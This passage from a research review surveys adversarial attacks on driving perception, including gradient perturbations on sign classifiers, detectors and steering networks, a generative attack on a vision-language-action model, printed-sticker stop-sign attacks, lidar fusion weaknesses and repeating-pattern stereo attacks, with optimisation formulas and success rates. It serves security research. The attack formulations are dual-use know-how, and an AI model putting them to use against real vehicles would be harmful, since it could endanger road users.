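Larger blocks improved accuracy under attack for some classifiers but not all, although Hsain and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. When blocks were three cells wide instead of one, the linear classifier kept 73% of its accuracy, up from 65%, but the decision tree kept 49%, down from 59%. The most striking gains came from the nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers, where longer feature lists may simply have made it easier to match an attacked picture to its memorised original.

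### The report of inherent robustness

Xue, Wu and Abhayaratne (2025), in *On the adversarial robustness of hand-crafted features*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They report that hand-crafted features are inherently resilient to adversarial perturbations, and they use this resilience to detect attacks on deep networks. Their score measures the difference in robustness between an image's scattering features and its network features. On ImageNet, it identified adversarial inputs with an average accuracy of 87.28% across several types of attack.

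Xue and colleagues used the same family of features as Su and Kempe, so the choice of feature cannot explain the disagreement, but the difference in what they measured can. Su and Kempe counted correct classifications after an attack on the whole system, including the fixed features. Xue and colleagues measured how differently the network's features and the scattering features respond, and used the gap to detect attacks. A perturbation optimised to move the network's features should move them more than it moves features the attacker did not target. The gap can therefore be large and useful for detection even if the scattering features would fail easily when attacked directly.

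Unlike both, Hsain and colleagues use edge histograms, which have no guarantee against magnifying small changes, and test them only with attacks transferred from other models. Their accuracies can't be compared with a detection rate, because a detector that is right 87% of the time could work well alongside a classifier that any direct attack would defeat.

The important question is therefore whether the detector would withstand an attacker who targets both sets of features at once. *MeetSafe* (Stenhuis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes current detectors in general as ineffective against white-box attacks. The word "inherent" overstates the detector's resilience unless that resilience holds when the attacker knows about the features.

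Other researchers add hand-engineered features to a network instead of replacing it. *SIFT-Graph* (2025) adds features from SIFT, a method that finds distinctive points in an image and describes the edges around each. This raised accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks with little or no loss on ordinary images, but it helped less against attacks that visibly altered structure and texture. Siddique, Browne and Grimshaw (2023), in *Lateralized Learning for Multi-Class Visual Classification Tasks*, built a system that classifies 200 kinds of bird using SIFT and edge histograms. They report that it beat deep networks by 1.36% to 49.22% on adversarial images and by 19.05% to 41.02% on ordinary ones. Part of its advantage under attack therefore probably comes from being a better bird classifier in general.

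### Colour and shape in traffic signs

Traffic signs suit hand-engineered features because their colours and shapes are bold. Eykholt and colleagues added a step to a sign classifier to extract the sign's dominant colour. If that colour is red, the classifier can only output a red sign, such as "stop" or "do not enter". This prevented more than 90% of attacks meant to make the classifier mistake a sign for one of a different colour.

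The extracted colour is protected because changing it requires a large change to the image. Turning a red face blue might mean changing the red and blue values of most of its pixels by about 0.6, which is 19 times the usual limit of 8/255. A person would also notice the change. The extracted colour is a robust feature as Ilyas and colleagues defined the term, and it remains robust even if the attacker knows how it is extracted, as long as the attack stays within its limit.

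However, colour cannot separate a stop sign from a "do not enter" sign. Eykholt and colleagues propose adding a shape extractor and accepting only labels that fit both colour and shape. They show that the combination is robust if each extractor is. But a robust shape extractor is harder to build than a colour one, because shape depends on edges and an attacker can disturb faint edges. The scheme also needs a rule for faded signs, coloured street lighting and signs half hidden by a branch. The original classifier must still distinguish between speed limit signs, which in many countries differ only in their digits.

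This is evidence for choosing robust features, not for returning to hand-engineered features in general. Engineers designed both the edge histogram and the colour extractor, but they didn't design the edge histogram to withstand an attacker.

### What learning from raw data contributes

Most of the vulnerability seems to come from statistical classification in general. Linear detectors of malicious PDFs that use hand-chosen keywords, nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and networks behind fixed filters have all failed under attack. Each uses a decision rule fitted to classify ordinary examples correctly, and the fitting does not penalise wrong answers on nearby inputs.

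A network that learns from raw pixels can rely on more fragile patterns than a classifier given hand-engineered features. Designing the features by hand can withhold some of these patterns, but it reduces accuracy. On unseen CIFAR-10 images, the best of the four non-neural classifiers that Hsain and colleagues cross-validated reached 41% accuracy with the basic histogram, while VGG16 reached 89%. Part of that gap must come from useful, robust information that the histogram discards.

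The strongest evidence against the simple claim that hand-engineered features are more robust than learned ones is the adversarially trained network in Su and Kempe's comparison. It learned all its features from pixels and kept 26% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the fixed features without noise kept almost none. Its features were more robust because its training had penalised errors on attacked pictures. For road signs, a fair comparison would train an edge-histogram recogniser and a network on the same signs, attack each with full knowledge of how it works, and also test each with random noise of the same size as the attack. CIFAR-10 results cannot replace that test, because a histogram loses much less of what matters in a stop sign than in a photograph of a cat.

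## Attacks on driving networks through changed sensor data

Researchers have also run gradient attacks on networks built for driving. In the experiments below, they change the data that reaches the network rather than the road itself, so they know the exact size of each change and can repeat the attack on the same frame. An attack succeeds if it changes the label a sign classifier gives or causes a large enough error in a steering network's output.

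### Traffic-sign classifiers

In *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification*, Tadessa, Iyangar and Chowdhury (2025) measured how large a change pushes a sign across a classifier's decision boundary. They used LISA, a collection of American signs filmed from a car, and a network with three convolutional layers that sorted 128-by-128-pixel images into 47 kinds of sign. They attacked the network with full knowledge of its weights.

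| Limit on the change to any value | Fast gradient sign method | Projected gradient descent, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 84.93 | 84.93 |
| 0.05 | not tested | 12.40 |
| 0.10 | 17.26 | 5.19 |
| 0.20 | 11.26 | 4.21 |
| 0.30 | 9.48 | 4.21 |
| 0.60 | 7.29 | not tested |

The researchers rescaled the pixel values to run from −1 to 1 before training. If the limits apply to the rescaled values, as is common when attack code works directly on the network's input, a limit of 0.05 is about 6 of the 256 brightness levels. If they apply to the original values, it is about 13 levels. Either way, a faint change cut accuracy from 85% to 12%.

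The lower rows are less informative. A limit of 0.60 lets every value move by at least 76 levels, and Tadessa and colleagues acknowledge that large perturbations eventually change what the picture seems to show. The iterative attack stops improving at 0.20 because its ten steps of 0.02 cannot move a value any further.

Tadessa and colleagues did not test random noise, but their table provides some of the missing evidence. At a limit of 0.10, the iterative attack changes the picture no more than the single-step attack does, yet accuracy under it was less than a third as high. The direction of the change must therefore matter, as it did for digits and photographs. A more serious weakness is that the network misread 15% of the signs before any attack.

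Most studies of sign attacks have used the same few small networks, mainly LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, asked whether the results hold for other networks. They trained these two, a third network designed for signs, and five general-purpose image networks on the 16 most common sign classes in LISA and on a German collection with 43 classes. All eight correctly classified more than 99% of the unaltered LISA test images.

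The attack was targeted and changed only part of the sign. One search found the region where changes pushed the network hardest towards the wrong label, and a second search altered the pixels in that region. At every step of this second search, the program randomly rotated, shifted and brightened the picture so that the result would not depend on one exact view. The attack set no fixed limit on the change to each pixel value, but penalties kept the changes faint and greyish in an "inconspicuous" version. A "visible" version relaxed these penalties.

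The general-purpose networks were harder to fool than the sign networks. The inconspicuous attack, which aimed to turn a LISA stop sign into "speed limit 45", made GTSRB-CNN give the wrong label with 80% confidence and the third sign network with 89%. EfficientNet, DenseNet and ResNet18 gave the same wrong label with only 47%, 35% and 31% confidence. Neither the inconspicuous nor the visible version fooled MobileNetV2 or ShuffleNetV2. The visible attack raised ResNet18's confidence in the wrong label to 89%, so part of its apparent resistance came from the penalties on the inconspicuous attack.

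These digital results come from single example signs, so they don't give a success rate over a test set. A failed targeted attack also doesn't show that the picture is far from every boundary, and a different search might have succeeded. Pavlitska and colleagues do show that a success rate measured on LISA-CNN, the easiest of the eight to attack, is little evidence of how often attacks would succeed on other sign recognisers.

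### How a detector loses an object

A detector has to find the sign in a full camera frame before anything can read it. It proposes thousands of candidate boxes, gives each a score for every class it knows, and reports only boxes whose score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If $K$ is the set of candidate boxes that cover the stop sign and $s_k$ is the score of box $k$, the sign vanishes when

$$\max_{k \in K} s_k(x+\delta) < \tau$$

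The boundary here is the set of frames on which the highest of these scores equals the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and the best box scores 0.80 for "stop". An attacker could swap the label by lowering "stop" to 0.45 and raising "speed limit 80" to 0.50. To hide the sign, the attacker must push every box that covers it below 0.25, or the detector would still report the sign from the next-best box.

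If an attack changes a sign's label, the planning software still receives a sign at a known position and can compare the label with a map. If an attack hides an object, the output is the same as for an empty road, so the software has nothing to check. Engineers can make hiding harder by lowering the detection threshold, but this causes more false detections. The reverse attack creates a phantom object by raising the score of a patch of background above the threshold.

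Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, attacked YOLOv8, a widely used detector, after setting it up to detect only stop signs. With only one class, the detector could not mislabel a sign, so it could only miss signs or report signs that weren't there. Under the fast gradient sign method, it found 61% of the signs and about 90% of the boxes it reported were correct, so most of its errors were missed signs.

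The single-step attack did about as much harm as random noise, under which the detector found 63% of the stop signs. Under Auto-PGD, an iterative attack that adapts its step size and is normally much stronger than a single step, the detector still found 89%. If the three perturbations were of similar size, the detector was failing because of disturbance in general, and using the gradient added almost nothing. Auto-PGD may have increased the training loss in ways that rarely pushed a box below the detection threshold. The experiment shows that a modest disturbance can make the detector miss stop signs, but it is poor evidence of a nearby decision boundary that only an adversary would find.

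A lidar detector uses thresholds in the same way, but its input is a list of points in space. An attacker can move, add or delete points, and measures the size of the change by how far points move or how many are altered. A distant car may return only a few dozen points, so deleting a handful might lower its score considerably. Zeng and colleagues describe an earlier black-box attack that exploits the gaps that naturally appear in lidar data where objects block the beam, though it needs many queries.

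### Success without a class boundary

Chen's group also attacked Supercombo, the network that the driver-assistance system openpilot uses to estimate the distance to the car ahead. They changed only the part of each frame that showed that car. The table gives the average error in metres.

| Distance to the car ahead | Random noise | Fast gradient sign method | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 m | 0.30 | 18.34 | 34.45 |
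| 20–40 m | 0.01 | 4.25 | 8.43 |
| 40–60 m | 0.03 | 3.92 | 8.11 |
| 60–80 m | 0.14 | 4.65 | 8.49 |

The direction of the change clearly mattered here, since noise had almost no effect. An average error of 34 metres for a car less than 20 metres away must mean that the network placed it much too far off, because an estimate can be too short by at most the true distance. Chen and colleagues suggest that nearby cars are more vulnerable because they fill more of the frame, which gives the attacker more pixels to change.

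For a continuous output $m(x)$ such as this distance, researchers usually choose a direction $d$, which is +1 or −1, and a threshold $t$, and count an attack as successful when

$$d\,\big(m(x+\delta) - m(x)\big) > t$$

This test compares the output with the network's own earlier answer, which may itself have been wrong.

Changes to a planned path are usually measured by the average distance between corresponding points on the old and new paths. This average treats sideways shifts and shifts along the lane alike. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so a one-metre sideways shift puts it over the line, while a one-metre shift along the lane may only make it arrive a moment earlier. Some researchers therefore count collisions and departures from the road instead, which reflects safety more directly but requires a simulator or a rule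 for deciding what would have happened.

### One perturbation for a whole sequence

Most attacks compute a new perturbation for every frame. In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) looked for a single perturbation that would disturb both steering and speed on every frame of a short driving video. They had full knowledge of the three networks they attacked. They tested CILR and CILRS on seven videos from the CARLA driving simulator, and MotionTransformer on seven real videos. The perturbation could change each pixel value by at most 2 of the 256 brightness levels in the simulated videos and 5 in the real ones.

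For each frame $x_n$ and each control $i$, the attack tries to reduce

$$L_i(x_n, \delta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\exp\left\{-\frac{d_i}{\beta}\big(m_i(x_n+\delta) - m_i(x_n)\big)\right\}$$

This number shrinks as the output moves in the chosen direction, here a right turn and more speed. The exponential gives the largest gradients to frames whose output has barely moved, so the search concentrates on them, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly. The method adds the losses over all frames and both controls, giving more weight to whichever control is lagging.

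On average, the perturbation turned CILRS's steering 29.2° to the right and raised its speed by 22.3 km/h, compared with 25.6° and 19.6 km/h for CILR. The networks output acceleration, which the researchers converted to speed. In a video where the car should stop at a red light, CILR turned by 43.4° and sped up by 26.3 km/h. MotionTransformer's outputs changed less, by 3.5° and 11 km/h. It also uses optical flow, an estimate of motion between frames, which the researchers did not alter.

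The attack's success rate depends heavily on the steering error threshold. The table gives the percentage of frames on which the error exceeded each threshold.

| Network | Over 3.5° | Over 14° | Over 21° | Over 28° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | 96.3 | 89.5 | 76.5 | 45.4 |
| CILR | 90.5 | 75.3 | 62.2 | 45.1 |
| MotionTransformer | 33.5 | 12.3 | 8.3 | 5.3 |

The fast gradient sign method, with the same limit and a fresh perturbation for each frame, moved CILRS's steering by only 1°. Changes of this size are therefore harmless in most directions, but the repeated search found a harmful one. It may not have found the most harmful one. Attacking steering alone produced an error of 23.7°, less than the 29.2° produced by attacking steering and speed together. The steering-only search could have chosen the two-control perturbation, so it must have missed the largest possible steering error.

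Zhang and colleagues count a steering error in the unintended direction as negative, which suits a test of how well an attack controls the steering but can hide danger. In one real video of a straight road, their method moved the steering 0.74° in the intended direction, and a rival method moved it 4.16° in the opposite direction. The rival method scored worse, although its larger error would probably be more dangerous for a passenger.

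The videos had between 15 and 66 frames, and the researchers tested each perturbation on the same frames they had used to make it. "Universal" therefore means that a perturbation worked throughout one recorded scene, and it might not work on another street. The perturbations also transferred poorly from CILRS to CILR, though the two designs are closely related. Steering had no effect on the recorded frames, whereas in a moving car a wrong turn changes the next image, which could make the error grow or let the network correct it.

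### Attacking a vision-language-action model

Zeng and colleagues designed Adversarial Flow Matching to exploit the Transformers in newer driving networks. They tested it on TransFuser, which combines camera and lidar data, and on SimLingo, a vision-language-action model in which an image encoder feeds a language model.

Instead of adding noise to pixels, the method makes a new version of the whole camera picture with an image generator:

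1. An encoder compresses the picture into a shorter list of numbers, and the generator converts that list into a noise-like starting point.
2. The attack adds one small perturbation to the starting point and another to the direction in which the generator moves from it.
3. The generator takes a single step back towards a picture, and a decoder restores the pixels.
4. The attack compares the features that the target's Transformer computes for the new picture with those for the original, and adjusts both perturbations to increase the difference.

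The method repeats the last three steps 50 times. In one part of the calculation, differences in the lower 45% of the image, where the road is, count three times as much as differences elsewhere. Both perturbations are limited to 0.03, but this limit applies to values inside the generator, so it can't be compared with a pixel limit such as 8/255. The attacker does not choose where the car goes, because the method only disturbs features and does not control how the rest of the network responds.

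The table compares the method of Zeng and colleagues with projected gradient descent. They counted an attack as successful if the new path led to a collision, left the road or strayed too far from the lane. SSIM measures how similar two images look, and identical images score 1.

| Network and scenes | Flow matching: success | Flow matching: SSIM | Gradient descent: success | Gradient descent: SSIM |
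|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, day | 87.1% | 0.961 | 95.5% | 0.795 |
| TransFuser, motorway | 88.2% | 0.881 | 92.0% | 0.732 |
| TransFuser, busy junctions | 69.4% | 0.876 | 85.0% | 0.722 |

The older attack succeeded more often but left more visible marks, so the new method's advantage is that it is harder to notice. The attack on TransFuser changed only the camera image, and the correct lidar data did not prevent most of the failures, at least in a network that combines the two sensors early.

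The researchers also let SimLingo drive ten simulated routes and attacked one frame in ten. It completed every route when it wasn't attacked, but under attack it covered on average only 17% of the distance and spent much of that time off the road. A cruder attack that only recolours the picture reduced completion to zero because the car stood still on every route, though it hit nothing. Zeng and colleagues rightly treat stopping and leaving the road as different failures.

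The paper understates what an attacker needs to know. It claims that knowing the target contains a Transformer is enough, but the results above used gradients from the target's own Transformer, which in practice requires its weights. In the transfer tests, which come closer to supporting the claim, pictures made against SimLingo fooled TransFuser 12.8% of the time, and pictures made against TransFuser fooled SimLingo 46.7% of the time.

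Even the larger figure is doubtful. All six attacks in the study scored between 45% and 51% in that direction, including the recolouring attack, which scored only 25% to 32% when aimed at SimLingo directly. An attack designed against another model should not work better on SimLingo than one designed against SimLingo itself. Many of these failures probably had another cause, such as camera pictures that SimLingo already handled badly. A test on unaltered pictures or random noise would have shown whether they did.

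### When the boundary lies between two paths

Some planners do have a true decision boundary, because they choose from a fixed set of candidate paths. They score each path using the camera images and drive the one with the highest score. An attacker only needs to make an unsafe path outscore the safe one to change the decision. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four such planners, three of which choose among 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 paths, respectively.

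Like rounding, picking the highest-scoring path gives no usable gradient, so the researchers replaced the chosen path, during the attack only, with a score-weighted average of all the candidates. They searched for a perturbation that pushed this average path towards reckless acceleration, the edge of the road or sudden braking. These aims partly conflict, so their relative weights affect which failure results. The attack used full knowledge of the network and changed only the front camera's image, by up to 8/255 per value.

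The attack succeeded on every planner, causing collisions that were the car's fault in between 25.8% and 50.7% of test scenes. Attacks with the same limit that tried only to disturb the visual features, or to raise the training loss, did less damage. Two of the planners had extra scores meant to predict collisions and departures from the road, but these did not protect them because the network also learns those scores and computes them from the same altered image. Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that the weak point is the lack of a later check on the chosen path that does not depend on learned scores.

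### Joint training and modular designs

Training everything together, from sensor to control, could plausibly make a car easier to attack. In a jointly trained network, gradients run from the planned path back to the pixels, so an attacker can search directly for input changes that cause bad driving. Someone who attacks a separate detector has to guess which missed object will cause harm. But an attacker who knows the whole modular system could replace its thresholds with smooth curves and search it in the same way. Hiding one pedestrian from the detector may also be enough to cause the intended harm.

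The evidence does not settle whether end-to-end or modular driving systems are more robust. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, a review of both designs, finds a lack of studies that compare them directly on robustness, and Sahu and colleagues note that most attack studies have targeted modular systems. Zeng and colleagues tested TransFuser, which they call "modular", and SimLingo, which they call "monolithic", but both learn to drive from sensor data, and the researchers tested them on different scenes. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) argues that the modules inside a jointly trained end-to-end network contribute unequally to its robustness.

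*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on three complete driving programs in the CARLA simulator, using patches placed in the simulated scene. Two of the programs, NEAT and TCP, have a rule that steers the car towards the next GPS target if the network's planned path points too far away from it. Some attacks misled the network but did not steer the car, because this rule or the software that turns the path into steering overrode the network's output. Attacks that made the car stop worked more readily across the programs, perhaps because the rule checks only direction and does not prevent unnecessary stops.

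This suggests that independent checks matter more than whether the stages were trained together, since an engineer can add a GPS rule to either design. A fair test would compare two systems with the same cameras, training data and image network, one trained jointly and the other in separate stages. The attacker would have full knowledge of both systems and the same limit on changes to the sensor data. Running each system with and without the same hand-written check would separate the effect of joint training from that of the check.

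### What access to the data assumes

To attack a real car this way, someone would have to change the image between the camera and the network, perhaps with malicious software on the car's computer or a tampered cable. They would usually also need the network's weights, which they might extract from another car of the same model.

Computing time is another obstacle. Bouzidi's group needed one to two seconds to compute each perturbation, and Zeng's group needed nearly seven, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels more than 90 metres. A simulator can be paused during the calculation, but on a real road the frame would be out of date by the time the attacker had finished. A perturbation like UniAda's avoids this delay if it still works on frames it was not made for, because software then only has to add it to each new frame.

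An intruder with this much access could also use cruder methods, such as replaying old footage. Concealment matters only if a person or a program inspects the images, and Wong and colleagues assume that no human is watching. The digital experiments are therefore more useful for studying the network than for predicting what criminals would do. They also don't set an upper limit on what a roadside attacker could achieve, because a sticker affects only a few pixels but isn't restricted to the slight changes that a digital attacker can make across the whole image.

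## Attacks with printed signs and other physical objects

A roadside attacker has to change something the camera will see, such as a road sign, because they can't edit the camera's image. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the difficulties this adds. The camera's distance and angle to the sign change as the car approaches, and the light may change too. The attacker can alter the sign but not its background. A change too faint for the camera to record has no effect, and printers don't reproduce every colour exactly.

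Distance alone removes much of a sign's visible detail. With a typical focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 76 centimetres wide covers 76 pixels of the image at 10 metres but only 10 pixels at 76 metres. At that distance, each pixel averages the light from a patch of the sign almost 8 centimetres across, so any finer pattern blurs away. Many recognisers then rescale the cropped sign to a fixed size, which mixes neighbouring pixels again. Viewing angle is also a problem for flat patches on solid objects such as cars, and *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) describes such patches as inevitably limited when angles and distances vary.

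Physical attacks can be harder to make than digital ones, but Chi, Msahli and colleagues (2025) judge in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* that defenders are worse off in the physical world, because attackers have more freedom to act covertly. Nobody can authenticate every object beside a road the way a car's computer can check its data for tampering.

### Optimising over many views

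The usual answer to changing views is to search for one perturbation that works on average over many of them:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{v \sim V}\Big[L\big(\theta,\ v(x + M\delta),\ y^*\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\|M\delta\|$$

Here $y^*$ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and the loss $L$ falls as the network assigns that label more probability. $V$ is a range of viewing conditions, and each $v$ drawn from it changes the picture's size, angle and brightness as they might change when a car approaches the sign. The mask $M$ is 1 on the parts of the sign that the attacker may alter and 0 everywhere else. The last term penalises large changes, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

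Suppose one pattern gives a loss of 0.1 in one view and 5 in nine others, while a second pattern gives a loss of 1 in all ten. Minimizing the loss on a stored picture of the first view would select the first pattern, but minimizing the average loss over all ten views would select the second, which averages 1 instead of about 4.5. Patterns that still work when the view changes tend to be coarse and strong, which makes them visible. The attacker therefore gives up imperceptibility and relies on people reading the sign correctly and ignoring the marks.

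The usefulness of the average depends on the choice of $V$. Eykholt's group included photographs of real signs taken from different positions, because simulated changes might miss physical effects. They also added a penalty for colours that print badly. In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) started from one picture and used only simulated changes of perspective, brightness and size.

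### The stop-sign stickers

In the best-known physical attack, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers, designed to pass for graffiti, on a real stop sign. They attacked two sign classifiers they had built themselves, using full knowledge of the weights. LISA-CNN, trained on 17 kinds of American sign, was 91% accurate on ordinary test images. GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs with American stop signs substituted for the German ones, was 95.7% accurate.

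In stationary tests, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 combinations of angle and distance, at 5 to 40 feet. LISA-CNN labelled the stickered sign "speed limit 45" in all 15. A second sticker design, made to look like graffiti lettering, succeeded in 10 of the 15, and all five failures were at 10 feet or closer. GTSRB-CNN gave the intended wrong label, "speed limit 80", in 12 of 15 views of a sign stickered to fool that network.

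The researchers then drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away with a smartphone camera on the car, at up to 20 miles per hour on a straight track, and classified every tenth frame. LISA-CNN gave the intended wrong label in 84.8% of these frames and GTSRB-CNN in 87.5%. A majority vote over the frames, which the researchers expected a car to use, would have given the same wrong label. Both classifiers reliably recognise a stop sign without stickers, so the stickers caused the errors.

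Some of the attacks succeeded only narrowly. In one view from 5 feet, LISA-CNN gave "speed limit 45" 37% confidence and "stop" 31%. In a separate attack on a right-turn sign, which succeeded in 11 of 15 views, the top-ranked wrong label had as little as 13% confidence. A recogniser with a minimum confidence threshold would have rejected many of these wrong labels, but it would then have had no reading of the sign.

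The researchers also cropped every frame to the sign by hand, whereas a car has to find the sign first. When they instead cropped semi-randomly, keeping most of the sign in the picture, the rate for the intended label fell to 70% for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN, while the rate for any wrong label was 90% and 100%, respectively. The stickers therefore still usually kept the networks from recognizing the stop sign, even when they did not produce the chosen speed limit.

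### Signs, logos and selection in DARTS

Sitawarin and colleagues replaced hand-cropping with a program that used a hand-designed algorithm to look for circles in each frame and a convolutional network to classify them. Besides altering traffic signs, they altered company logos and drew coloured shapes on blank round signs so that the program would classify them as traffic signs where a person saw none.

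The table gives the percentage of cases in which the network produced the wrong label that the attack was designed to cause. The second network had a different design but the same training data, and the researchers did not use it to make the attacks.

| Starting picture | Digital | Digital, simulated views | Drive-by | Second network, digital | Second network, drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
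| Traffic sign | 54.3 | 36.7 | 92.8 | 7.1 | 96.7 |
| Logo | 85.7 | 65.1 | 52.5 | 14.3 | 32.7 |
| Blank sign with a shape | 29.4 | 18.7 | 96.5 | 3.3 | 97.7 |

The digital and road columns measure different things, so the higher road figures for two of the three attacks don't necessarily mean that those attacks worked better on the road. The digital figures measure how often a design works, over 140 to 440 attempts each. For the road, the researchers printed only two signs of each type, chosen because they had done well under simulated views, and the last column reports only the better sign of each pair. The road figures therefore show what an attacker can achieve by trying many designs on a computer and printing the best.

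That is a realistic way to attack, so the selection doesn't invalidate the road results. But a 97.7% success rate for one sign against a second network is weak evidence of general transfer when only 3.3% of the digital attempts of that type transferred. The test conditions were also undemanding. The car approached from 25 metres at about 16 km/h, and the success rate counts only frames in which the program had detected a sign. The altered traffic signs were speed limit signs made to be read as other speed limits, which the researchers suggest may have made success easier.

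Unlike the stop-sign stickers, the logos expose a weakness in classifiers trained only on traffic signs, which have to label every picture as some traffic sign, even if it is unlike anything in their training data. The classifier gave unaltered logos unstable, low-confidence labels, which a program can filter out, but it gave altered logos a steady label with confidence close to that of a real sign. Adversarial training reduced the attacks' digital success rate to 2.5% for traffic signs but only to 11.4% for logos, probably because the training had used only traffic signs.

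*DARTS* also includes signs that show one picture from the camera's height and another from the driver's eye level. In an indoor test, the network correctly classified whichever sign was visible from each camera position. These signs deceive the car's occupants about what the camera records, but they reveal no fault in the network, because a person looking at the recorded image would give the same answer.

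### What later work found about sign attacks

The 2017 stickers attacked a classifier, but a car needs a detector, and detectors were harder to fool with physical signs. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, reports that several studies found such signs were not then dangerous to object detectors. Eykholt's group replied that an improved version of their method fooled one detector, YOLO. Sitawarin and colleagues mention two physical attacks on another type of detector, both needing large perturbations.

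The choice of classifier also flattered the original result, since LISA-CNN was the easiest to attack of the eight networks that Pavlitska's group compared.

*Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) tested models against simulated stickers. It treats the resulting robust accuracy as a lower bound on their accuracy against real stickers, because printing and placement errors would weaken the attack. This is reasonable for a given attack, but a better one could still lower the figure. In the paper's own tests, a multi-sticker variant of the 2017 method outperformed all the other attacks.

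None of these sign studies involved a complete driving system, which may track a sign over many frames or compare it with a map.

### Lidar, and two sensors together

A lidar mainly measures shape, by timing laser pulses reflected from surfaces, and a sticker hardly changes the shape of a sign. To mislead a lidar detector with an object, an attacker has to change where the reflected points lie, which usually means changing the object's shape. Because the camera also captures that shape, a single object can disturb both sensors. To search for such an object, the attacker can add a lidar loss to the camera loss in the formula above.

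*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) cites one earlier study of an attack on a sensor, which uses no deceptive object, and one of an attack with physical objects. In the first, Sato and co-workers examined how realistic it is to use a laser to insert false points into the lidar data of a fast-moving vehicle. In the second, Yang and co-workers used 3D-printed objects to probe driving systems that combine lidar with cameras.

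Engineers often justify a second sensor by multiplying error rates. If a camera detector misses 1 object in 100 and a lidar detector also misses 1 in 100, both should miss the same object only once in 10,000. This holds only if the errors are independent. In general,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{camera misses}) \times P(\text{lidar misses} \mid \text{camera misses})$$

Small, distant or partly hidden objects are hard for both cameras and lidar to detect, so the two detectors tend to miss the same objects. If each misses 1 object in 100 and their errors are independent, both miss the same object 1 time in 10,000. If the lidar detector instead misses half of the objects that the camera detector misses, the joint rate is 1 in 200, which is fifty times as high. An attacker can raise it further by choosing an object that both detectors are likely to miss, so error rates measured on ordinary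 traffic are of little use for predicting how the detectors will perform under a deliberate attack.

The rule for combining the sensors' data matters just as much. If the car reports an obstacle when either sensor detects one, an attacker must fool both sensors to hide an obstacle but only one to create a phantom. If the car requires both sensors to agree, the reverse is true. A network trained on camera and lidar data together learns its own rule, which may rely heavily on one sensor. TransFuser usually failed under the camera attack by Zeng's group, even though its lidar data stayed correct.

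A car may have no sensor besides its camera that can read a sign, because lidar detects a flat plate on a pole whatever is printed on it. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that other sensors might still show that a sign does not fit its surroundings, such as a high speed limit where the car's position suggests a junction, but they did not test this.

### Striped patterns and stereo depth

Two cameras can share a failure that neither would have alone. A stereo system estimates distance from the shift, or disparity, between an object's positions in the left and right images. If the cameras are a distance $B$ apart and have a focal length of $f$ pixels, an object with a disparity of $d$ pixels is at a distance of

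$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 30 centimetres apart, the back of a car 10 metres away has a disparity of 30 pixels. To find that number, the system compares a small patch of the left image with patches at different shifts in the right image. *DepthVanish* (2025) writes this as choosing the disparity with the lowest matching cost:

$$d^*(x) = \arg\min_d\ C(x,d)$$

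If the surface has a pattern that repeats every $s$ pixels, then $C(x,d) \approx C(x,d+ns)$ for any whole number $n$, and several disparities fit almost equally well. With a repeat of 10 pixels, shifts of 20, 30 and 40 pixels all match, which correspond to depths of 15, 10 and 7.5 metres. A little image noise can determine which shift matches best.

Researchers at the University of Florida and two Japanese universities projected a repeating pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system placed part of the vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team used simulations and a real vehicle at a controlled test site, and found the weakness in several sensors, algorithms and learned models. The University of Florida described the work in *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a September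 announcement of a paper due at a security conference in November. The announcement gives no success rates, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that the error can occur without an attacker, because fences and other regularly spaced objects can also cause it. This differs from most adversarial inputs, which almost never arise by accident.

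The failure starts with ambiguity in the data. A hand-designed matching algorithm has no learned decision boundary, yet it fails on the same patterns, and replacing learned features with hand-engineered ones would leave the repeats just as hard to tell apart. This ambiguity doesn't make an error inevitable, because the car's outline, its apparent size and where its tyres meet the road all indicate how far away it is. A network can learn to use these cues, but a simple matching algorithm that compares small patches cannot.

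There is some evidence that networks do more than match patches. *DepthVanish* repeated a texture within a small patch 7 metres away, and the network estimated the distance as 7.1 metres. The paper's conference abstract says that such textures had worked in digital tests but performed poorly as physical patches, and that a more structured arrangement was much more effective. The Florida team reports that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. The two findings are compatible if success depends on the particular pattern and system, but they show that not all stripes will fool every stereo camera.

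Learning a decision boundary can introduce faults. In *Revisiting Non-Parametric Matching Cost Volumes for Robust and Generalizable Stereo Matching*, Cheng, Wu and Healey ask whether stereo networks learn to match points between two images. Their attacks change corresponding points in the two images consistently, as paint on a real surface would. The correct match therefore remains a good one, so a large error suggests that the network relies on something other than matching, unless the change has also created a false match.

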